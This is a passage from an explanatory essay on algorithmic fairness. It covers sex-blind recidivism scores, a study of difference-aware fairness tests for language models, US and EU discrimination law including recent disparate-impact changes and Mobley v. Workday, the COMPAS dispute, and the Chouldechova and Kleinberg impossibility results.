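The question is harder in criminal justice, where courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, citing work by Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp, report that common tools that ignore sex tend to overestimate the risk for women and underestimate it for men. Suppose that among people with a certain record, 40% of men and 20% of women reoffend, and that four-fifths of the past cases are men. A model that ignores sex will give everyone with that record the average risk, 36%. That is slightly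 too low for the men and far too high for the women, some of whom may go to jail because of it.

The size of the error varies. Two studies examined the violent crime score of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool American courts use before trial. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) describes the tool as harsher for women. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) also found, in data from Kentucky, that men committed new violent offenses more often than women with the same score, but judged the difference small enough to treat the score as accurate for both sexes.

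Including sex would correct the error, but it would also raise men's scores. A man might then stay in jail when a woman with the same record would go home. Like the women in *Manhart*, he could object that a generalization can be true of men as a group without being true of him. If courts leave sex out, a generalization still harms women, because the model scores them by an average that consists mostly of men. Facts that explain why women reoffend less, if researchers can find them, would be a better basis for the score than sex or the mixed average.

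### Testing whether language models differentiate where they should

A chatbot can also make mistakes by ignoring relevant differences between people. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, blame such mistakes on a failure to distinguish fair differentiation from harmful prejudice. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 counted any difference in how a model treated groups as a fault. A model that ignored group membership could get a perfect score on those tests.

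They wrote eight new tests of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions, the right answer treats groups differently, and in the other half it treats them the same. Four of the tests are about facts, including American law. One question describes a clothing store that bans headwear at work and asks which item the store might forbid a job applicant to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because employers must make reasonable allowances for religion. The other four tests depend on values. Their questions include which of two stereotypes is more harmful and who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

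The researchers report two measures. *Difference awareness* is the share of correct answers on questions that call for differentiation. *Contextual awareness* measures whether a model differentiates only where it should. Suppose a model correctly picks out a group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly picks one out in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 600 / 1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600 / (600 + 200), or 0.75. Random guessing gives 1/3 on both.

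Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on popular fairness tests, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on them but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Models with more general knowledge had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Developers have released many newer models since then, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the popular tests are still flawed, because a test that rewards models for ignoring differences between groups can't detect when ignoring them is a mistake.

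The researchers also tried instructions meant to reduce bias, such as telling the model not to rely on stereotypes. These lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, even on factual questions. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences led models to differentiate even where they shouldn't.

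The results on values are open to dispute. One test question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans into certain occupations, and "neither" is marked wrong where Black Americans are underrepresented. Someone who holds the narrow view would answer "neither" on principle. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject the values behind such questions. They advise users to choose tests that suit their purpose, and generally not to average the scores.

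## How does the law separate lawful from unlawful differentiation?

In discrimination cases, American and European courts mostly ask two questions. The first is whether someone treated a person worse because of a protected characteristic. If not, they ask whether a neutral rule put a protected group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. Since 2025, the US federal government has been trying to make the second question much narrower.

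### The American tests

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Supreme Court applied in its *Manhart* ruling on pensions, forbids employers to treat people worse because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this *disparate treatment*. An employer who removes race from a model but adds postcodes to keep Black applicants out is still treating them worse because of their race. If nobody chose the postcodes for that purpose, a claim of disparate treatment will usually fail.

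*Disparate impact* covers neutral rules with unequal effects. It comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a company that required workers to have a high school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it thought Congress cared about the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

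*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact claim. Title VII covers employers rather than lenders, but the lender's numbers can illustrate the steps.

First, the person complaining must show that a particular practice causes the unequal effect. In a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court held that it wasn't enough to show that cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and other staff mostly white. The workers had to identify which hiring practice was responsible. This is difficult with a model that combines hundreds of features, but the statute lets a court treat a decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts.

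Federal agencies have used the *four-fifths guideline* since 1978 to judge whether a gap is large enough to matter. They generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of an unequal effect. The lender approves 30% of B and 70% of A, so B's rate is about 43% of A's, far below 80%. The guideline is a rule of thumb, and falling below it doesn't make a practice illegal.

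It would also be a poor target. To reach 80% by approving more people, the lender would have to approve 56% of B, and the 260 extra loans to low scorers would turn its profit of 300 units into a loss of 714. It could also reach 80% by refusing 325 of the people it now approves in A, which would cost only 97.5 units but help nobody in B.

At the second step, the employer must show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The lender could point out that 90% of the people it approves repay, compared with 30% of those it rejects, and that this holds in both groups.

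If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a less unequal effect. Using the rent records could be such an alternative for the lender. If they cost less than the 60 units that the extra loans to B would earn, the lender has little excuse not to buy them. If they cost more, it can argue that the alternative isn't equally effective, since the Supreme Court has said that cost is relevant. B's approval rate would still be only 71% of A's with the records, but the lender might have done all that the law requires.

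### The European tests

In European law, *direct discrimination* is close to disparate treatment. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes a British medical school that wrote a program in the 1980s to copy the decisions of its human selectors. The selectors had favored white men, so the program subtracted points from women and from applicants who weren't white. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated illegally.

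In the European Union, an employer or business can justify direct discrimination only on grounds that the legislation lists. Under the directive on race, for example, a person's ethnicity may count if it is a "genuine and determining occupational requirement", as it might be for an actor. Better prediction isn't on the list, so a lender couldn't defend using ethnicity by proving that it made credit scores more accurate. The directive on employment, however, allows a broader range of justifications for treating people differently by age.

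*Indirect discrimination* occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Lawyers call the test for this exception *proportionality*. Avoiding defaults is a legitimate aim, and the lender's score is an appropriate means because it predicts repayment. A court would have to decide whether the score is necessary, since rent records could serve the same aim with less harm to B. It would also have to decide whether the gap was large enough to count as a particular disadvantage, because EU law has no fixed percentage like four-fifths.

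Whether the law allows A and B to be treated differently depends largely on which trait separates them. The EU's race directive covers ethnic origin in loans as well as jobs, but the directive that covers religion applies only to employment, so an applicant refused a loan because of religion would need to rely on national law.

### People who share no protected trait

Some Dutch insurers charged customers more for car insurance if their house number included a letter, as in 4A. Presumably the insurers' records showed that people at such addresses had more accidents. House numbers aren't a protected characteristic, so these customers could complain of indirect discrimination only if the rule also disadvantaged a legally protected group.

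Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call the remaining cases *unfair differentiation*. They imagine an electricity company whose records show that 5% of the people with a certain car, postcode and range of birth years leave without paying, owing an average of €1,000. The company asks everyone with those features for a deposit of €1,000, and everyone else for €100. They assume that the group has the same mix of ethnicities, ages and sexes as the whole country.

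For every 100 people in this group, 95 have to pay a €1,000 deposit because of what the other five will do. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give three reasons why this might be unfair. If the group is poor, the deposit makes existing inequality worse. The features that define the group may seem unrelated to paying bills. The prediction is also wrong about most of the people it affects. They don't claim that every such rule is unfair, and the last reason would count against almost any prediction.

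Whether the law can help depends on how it lists protected traits. The EU directives have closed lists, so a court can't add car models to them. Article 20 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says only that "everyone is equal before the law", which in theory covers any difference in treatment. Other laws fall between these two, giving examples of protected traits but leaving room for more. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination on grounds "such as" sex, race and religion "or other status", although the European Court of Human Rights doesn't accept every conceivable trait as a status.

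With a closed list, businesses know in advance which grounds they may not use, but machine learning can create new groups faster than legislators can name them. An open list could protect those groups. However, every classifier treats people differently on some ground, so under a fully open list people could challenge any classifier, and courts would have to decide each time whether the difference in treatment was justified. In the electricity company's case, a judge might ask whether a smaller deposit would be enough.

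### Ignoring traits or protecting groups

Lawyers also disagree about what discrimination law is for. On the *anticlassification* view, the law should stop people from using traits such as race to decide how to treat someone, whichever group benefits. On the *antisubordination* view, which the legal scholar Owen Fiss set out in an early form in 1976, the law should stop practices that keep a disadvantaged group below others. Even rules that ignore race can have this effect, and taking race into account may help to undo it.

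The two views agree about segregation laws, which classified people in order to subordinate them. They disagree about correcting a model, as the lender's options show.

| Possible correction | Anticlassification | Antisubordination |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the 15 repaid loans in B that the files record as defaults | Accept, because the records were false | Accept |
| Buy rent records for low scorers in both groups | Accept if the aim is better prediction; some would object if the aim is to approve more of B | Accept |
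| Buy rent records only for low scorers in B | Reject, because the lender uses group membership | Accept |
| Train the model to approve more of B, but hide group membership when it scores new applicants | Object to the purpose, although the final model doesn't use the trait | Accept if people in B benefit |
| Use a lower threshold for B | Reject | Accept in principle, but 70% of the extra loans would default |

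American employment law follows anticlassification in one respect. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact fits the antisubordination view better, because it concerns how a rule affects groups. But supporters of anticlassification can also accept it as a way to expose employers who hide their motives.

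Checking a model for unequal effects also requires knowing which groups people belong to. This can be hard in Europe, where data protection law generally forbids organizations from processing information about ethnicity, health or religion. The exceptions are limited, so a lender may lack the data to find out whether its model harms a protected group.

### What changed in the United States

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to move away from disparate impact. According to the order, as quoted by the Justice Department, this kind of liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of illegal discrimination wherever outcomes differ in certain circumstances. That overstates the law, since an employer can win at the second step by justifying its practice. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring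 Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory.

In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, a separate part of the 1964 Act that covers programs receiving federal money. The department reasoned that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination, and that Congress had added disparate impact to Title VII but never to Title VI.

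In its June 2026 memo, the Office of Legal Counsel dealt with Title VII itself. It started from the premise that the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to push others to do so. It argued that nearly every hiring test affects some group unequally, so employers who could be liable for that effect will feel pressure to change their decisions according to race.

The memo's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had outscored others and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that throwing out the results was itself illegal discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. The Court did not decide whether the disparate-impact doctrine is constitutional.

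To avoid that conflict, the memo treats disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, and it changes each step of the test. The person complaining must show that the practice itself, not some outside factor, caused the gap. The employer need only show that the practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose, and practices such as aptitude tests and background checks count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise. Any alternative must work just as well, and the employer can reject it if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably open to debate.

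Under these rules, an accurate model would be very hard to challenge. The lender's score would easily count as rational because it predicts repayment. If people in B repay less often because employers refused to hire them, the lender could call that an outside cause. Hellman's complaint about compounding injustice would then have almost no legal force. A pointless feature, like the landline that didn't help the lender predict repayment, might still be illegal, but only if someone could find it and show its effect.

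The memo is right that employers may respond to a statistical gap by favoring one group, and the lender's cheapest way to meet the four-fifths guideline shows how bad the results can be. But employers can also look for a better test. The memo says that even a neutral change, if made to alter racial balance, is intentional discrimination against the group that loses out. Buying rent records for everyone need not deprive anyone in A of a loan, so it is hard to see who the victim would be.

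The narrower reading is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where Duke Power lost despite a finding that it had not intended to discriminate. According to the memo, this finding was doubtful. The company had strictly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. These facts make its motives suspicious, but the Court didn't rely on them when it ruled that good intentions were no defense.

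The National Women's Law Center, a civil rights group, argues in its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) that the changes would make it easier for employers to exclude capable workers. A group of former EEOC leaders called the memo "legally flawed", according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

Lawyers disagree about whom the memo binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies. Both say the memo isn't a court ruling, so workers can still sue employers for disparate impact under Title VII.

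Federal agencies have begun to act on it. OPM, the federal personnel office, removed references to the 1978 guidelines, which include the four-fifths figure, from its hiring regulations. In October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House, for review, a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's published timetable, described in the National Law Review, projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027.

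### States and the European Union

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. New York amended its human rights law to make explicit that a neutral employment practice can be illegal because of its effects, without proof of a discriminatory motive. The employer must justify the practice, and even then a worker can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma for employers, who risk a lawsuit if they keep a test with unequal results and perhaps another if they change it because of race.

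Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

Colorado and the EU have tried to regulate the systems before anyone sues. In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring the developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It was due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to the end of June so they could rewrite it. The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, classifies most systems for credit scoring and recruitment as high-risk. Their developers must examine the training data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027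 at the latest.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known American test of these rules is a case against Workday, whose software helps employers handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026).

Workday didn't employ Mobley or decide whether to hire him, so the court first had to consider whether he could sue it. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue, on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its tools. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other older applicants to join an age-discrimination collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. A further attempt to get claims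 dismissed failed in June 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims under California law can also go ahead because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

These rulings decide which claims the court will hear and who may bring them as a group, not whether the software discriminates. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Workday's tools scored or screened them and that this put protected groups at a disadvantage.

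The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the collective. It also argues that the case concerns three separate tools. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them using different data, and each customer chooses which to switch on and how to set them up.

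This is the requirement to identify a particular practice, applied to software. One trial could settle whether the tools have an unequal effect if they work much the same way for every employer, but there may be hundreds of separate practices to examine if each customer's settings make a real difference. Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that a hearing on the proposed classes is due in March 2027, and Mills dates the hearing on the age collective to 9 March.

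The June memo may have little effect on the age claims. It doesn't bind the court, and it explicitly does not address age discrimination, because the Constitution restricts the use of age much less than the use of race. Workday could cite the memo's reasoning against the race claims, but the judge would decide whether it was persuasive. If she refuses to let the applicants sue as a group, they can still bring individual cases, but each would have to pay for experts to analyze how the software treated thousands of other people.

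## Why do reasonable measures of fairness conflict?

The four-fifths guideline compares the shares of each group that an employer selects. Someone who cares more about mistakes, or about what a score means, would compare different numbers and might reach the opposite verdict on the same employer. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how people who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that they can't all hold at once. The argument resumed in 2016 over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

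### Three measures and the complaints behind them

Let G be an applicant's group and S the score. Let D = 1 if the lender approves the applicant and D = 0 if not. As before, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and Y = 0 if not.

*Equal selection rates*, also called independence or demographic parity, means that the lender approves the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).

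Statistical parity addresses the complaint that too few people in B get loans. The lender fails this test because it approves 70% of applicants in A and 30% in B. Anyone can check this without knowing who would have repaid, which Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, say helps to explain why many legal frameworks rely on the test. But the test doesn't take into account which members of each group are selected. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The people chosen carelessly perform worse, and their group acquires a bad track record.

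*Equal error rates*, also called separation or equalized odds, means that people with the same true outcome face the same risk of a mistake in both groups:

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = B), and

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B).

The first line compares *false negative rates*, here the share of creditworthy people the lender refuses. The other compares *false positive rates*, the share of would-be defaulters it approves. Both kinds of mistake favor people in A. The lender refuses 90 of A's 720 creditworthy applicants (12.5%) and 210 of B's 480 (43.75%), so a creditworthy applicant in B could rightly complain that she was more likely to be refused than one in A. The lender also approves 70 of A's 280 would-be defaulters (25%), but only 30 of B's 520 (5.8%).

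*Calibration within groups* means that a score is equally accurate whichever group a person belongs to. For every score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s.

If this condition fails, people can complain that the same score means different things for different groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that a decision-maker would then have a clear incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. The lender meets the condition because its scores are accurate in both groups.

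*Predictive parity* is a related requirement that applies to decisions instead of scores. It requires the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of selected people who have the outcome, to be equal across groups. The lender's PPV is 90% in both groups. When a model gives many different scores, a calibrated score can still have unequal PPVs, because a larger share of one group's selected people may score far above the threshold.

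According to Barocas and colleagues, ordinary training often produces approximate calibration even when that isn't a goal, as long as the model can infer group membership from the features. When base rates differ, an ordinary model will therefore tend to pass the calibration test and fail the other two, much as the lender does.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10, based on more than 100 factors that don't include race. In May 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how ProPublica's reporters matched scores from Broward County, Florida, with court and jail records for the following two years. They counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime in that time, and treated every score of 5 or more as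 "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| **Total** | **3,696** | **2,454** |

Here the "positive" outcome is reoffending, so a false positive is someone who was rated higher risk but didn't reoffend. This mistake hurts a defendant, whereas a false negative hurts a loan applicant.

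Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants as low risk.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that its scores indicated the same risk of reoffending for both races. Of the people rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. These rates were closer at some individual scores. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed the data in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* and found that 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants with a score of seven reoffended. Northpointe called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with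 different distributions of scores.

Both sides' figures were correct, but they divided the same numbers of people by different totals. The 805 Black defendants in the table are 45% of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend and 37% of those rated higher risk. The 349 white defendants are 23% of the white defendants who didn't reoffend and 41% of those rated higher risk. The rate is therefore higher for Black defendants by the first measure and for white defendants by the second. ProPublica mixed up the two totals in its reply to Northpointe, where it wrote that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants were misclassified". The correct figure for that group is 37%.

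A judge wants to know how many people with a given score reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the software is to label him dangerous. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the scores could therefore be unbiased from the judge's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

Northpointe objected that ProPublica should not have grouped medium scores with high ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replies that the disparity is larger when only high scores are counted, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as their white counterparts to get one. The criminologists Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown that COMPAS was racially biased. Their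 tests found that COMPAS was calibrated, which doesn't contradict the error rates in the table.

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. It therefore kept over 40% more reoffenders than it should have, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This affects the base rates and the PPVs. It should not affect the false positive rates, which were the basis of ProPublica's main charge, because they depend only on people who didn't reoffend.

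### How base rates tie the measures together

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained why both sides could be right. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derives a single equation that links the error rates to the positive predictive value (PPV) and the base rate.

Suppose a group has N applicants and a base rate of p, so that pN of them would repay. The *true positive rate*, or TPR, is the share of those people whom the lender approves, which is 1 minus the false negative rate. The lender then approves TPR × pN people who repay. If FPR is the false positive rate, it also approves FPR × (1 − p)N people who default. Among approved applicants, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

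[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's relation:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

For the lender's group A, the formula gives (0.72/0.28) × (0.1/0.9) × 0.875 = 0.25. For group B, it gives (0.48/0.52) × (0.1/0.9) × 0.5625 = 0.058. Both results match the rates found by counting.

Suppose that two groups have the same PPV and TPR. The last two factors on the right are then equal, so the groups can have equal false positive rates only if p/(1 − p) is also equal, which means equal base rates. The exceptions are classifiers that select no one who lacks the outcome or no one who has it, because one of the factors is then zero.

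In ProPublica's data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With base rates this different, no cut-off could have given COMPAS both equal PPVs and equal error rates. The PPVs differed slightly, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, which narrowed the gap in false positive rates. If the PPV had been 59% for both races, with the same true positive rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 53% instead of 45%.

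The lender faces the same constraint if it tries to refuse creditworthy people at the same rate in A and B. It can treat A worse by refusing 250 more of A's high scorers, chosen at random, or it can approve more people in B. To refuse only 12.5% of B's creditworthy applicants, the lender must approve 420 of the 480, which is 150 more than now. Only 30% of B's low scorers would repay, so it must approve 500 of them to reach those 150.

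| What the lender does | Approved people who repay (A, B) | Creditworthy people refused (A, B) | Defaulters approved (A, B) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its present rule | 90%, 90% | 12.5%, 43.75% | 25%, 5.8% | 300 |
| Refuses 250 more high scorers in A | 90%, 90% | 43.75%, 43.75% | 16.1%, 5.8% | 225 |
| Approves 500 low scorers in B | 90%, 52.5% | 12.5%, 12.5% | 25%, 73.1% | −1,650 |

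If the lender refuses more people in A, the two groups still have equal PPVs (the share of approved borrowers who repay), but A's defaulters are still nearly three times as likely as B's to get a loan. If it instead approves more people in B, B's PPV falls to 52.5%, so almost half of all B's borrowers would default. B's defaulters would also become more likely than A's to get a loan, by a much wider gap than the original one.

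Equalizing one error rate at a fixed PPV can sharply raise the other in courts too. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS had the same PPV for both races and its false positive rate for Black defendants fell to the white rate, it would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% in ProPublica's data. She thought it might be better to let the PPVs differ, which a court could do by using a different cut-off for each race.

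### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's relation is about decisions made at a particular cut-off. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result about the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
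- *Balance for the negative class*: people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions apply the idea of equal error rates to scores. The lender fails both, because people who would repay have an average score of 0.825 in A and about 0.64 in B, and people who would default have an average score of 0.45 in A and about 0.33 in B.

The theorem states that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction. The proof needs little more than school algebra. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the outcome. For example, 300 people with a score of 0.9 contribute 270 to the total, and 270 of them repay. So if y is the average score of people who would repay and x is the average score of people who would default, a group with base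 rate p must satisfy

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

This equation describes a straight line, which is x = 2.57(1 − y) for A and x = 0.92(1 − y) for B. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the point (x, y) must lie on both lines. The lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where prediction is perfect because everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone who would default scores 0.

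If the base rates are equal, the two lines are the same and the conflict disappears. A lender could then meet all three conditions by giving every applicant the base rate as a score, though that wouldn't help it choose between them. More informative scores may also meet the conditions.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come very close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or the predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem still applies if the lender goes back to loan officers, because the proof uses only the scores and the outcomes, regardless of whether a person or a machine assigned the scores.

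### Equal selection rates conflict with the other two

Equal error rates also conflict with equal selection rates when one group has a larger share of creditworthy people. Suppose the lender approved 87.5% of creditworthy people and 25% of defaulters in each group. It would approve 70% of A, but only 0.48 × 87.5% + 0.52 × 25% = 55% of B, because a smaller share of B is creditworthy. With equal error rates, the approval rates could match only if the lender approved defaulters as often as people who repay.

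Bargh and colleagues give a hypothetical example of such a lender. A bank receives mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and from 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. In both groups, it shortlists 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't. Its selection rates and error rates are equal across the groups, but its shortlist is no better than a random draw. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether the base rates differ before enforcing equal selection rates.

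Calibration conflicts with equal selection rates because each group's calibrated scores average to its base rate, which is 0.72 in A and 0.48 in B. If the same share of each group scored above every possible threshold, the two averages would be equal. A lender can still use calibrated scores to approve equal shares of A and B, but only by applying a different rule to each group.

### What the theorems say about unavoidability

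ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported in 2016 that four groups of researchers had independently found the conflict. The headline overstates the mathematical result. A gap in error rates was inevitable for COMPAS only because its scores meant roughly the same thing for both races, and its developer could have designed them differently. The article reports that Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often for Black and white defendants, but this widened the gap in how often a higher-risk rating was correct. That rate stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants.

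Some measured inequality is unavoidable whenever base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, but the theorems don't determine its size or which group it favors. With the rent records for B, the lender's PPV would still be 90% in both groups, but it would refuse only 30 of B's 480 creditworthy applicants, or 6.25%, half the rate in A. Those applicants would have far less to complain about. Some inequality would remain, because defaulters in A would still be more likely to get loans than those in B, at 25% against 9.6%.

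The base rates used in the algebra are also uncertain, because COMPAS was judged against arrests and police never identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Uneven policing could therefore explain part of the difference in base rates, and so part of the gap in error rates.

Smola and Smola have proved a broader result, that no finite list of fairness tests can certify that a model is fair. If the two groups' data differ at all, there is always another test that comes out unequal, even when the groups' base rates are the same. But their definition of a test is very wide. For example, if more people in A than in B own bicycles, the groups fail a test of "equal shares of cyclists", though few people would mind. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every model fails a test that matters.

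These proofs don't depend on what the groups are, so they apply to new and experienced drivers as much as to Black and white defendants. New drivers have more accidents, so an insurer with a calibrated but imperfect score will wrongly label careful new drivers as risky more often than careful experienced ones. Showing that the insurer wrongs those new drivers would take a moral argument about who should bear the burden of its mistakes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make an argument of that kind about COMPAS. They think Black and white defendants with equal scores should be treated equally, but that because the errors fall more heavily on Black defendants, there is a duty to look for policies that make errors less harmful. For example, a court could replace money bail with electronic monitoring. The error rates would be just as unequal, but fewer people would go to jail because of them.

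## Which fairness measures can be satisfied together?

When base rates differ, the impossibility theorems rule out exactly meeting several fairness conditions with a single score, but they leave room for compromise. Researchers have tried equalizing only one kind of error, applying the conditions at different stages, replacing calibration with a weaker condition, and accepting small gaps. Most of these compromises work better when predictions are more accurate.

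### Equalizing one kind of error

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* how a lender could keep its scores calibrated and equalize only one kind of error. They measure error by the average score among people with the same outcome. People who would default should ideally all score 0, but they average 0.45 in A and 0.33 in B, so the error is larger in A.

Their method evens this out by withholding information about B. The lender replaces the scores of randomly chosen people in B with B's base rate, 0.48. The scores stay calibrated, because 48% of a random sample of B would repay. To raise the average for B's defaulters to 0.45, the lender would have to replace the scores of 79% of B. Nobody with a score of 0.48 gets a loan, so the lender would approve only about 62 people in B instead of 300. Creditworthy people in B would also fall further behind creditworthy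 people in A, because their average score would drop from 0.64 to 0.51 while the average in A stayed at 0.825.

This method can't equalize the average scores of creditworthy people in A and B. Even if everyone in A were given A's base rate as their score, creditworthy people there would average 0.72, still above B's 0.64. But with the rent records for B, creditworthy people in B would average 0.85, slightly more than in A, and the lender could remove the difference by replacing the scores of only 6% of B.

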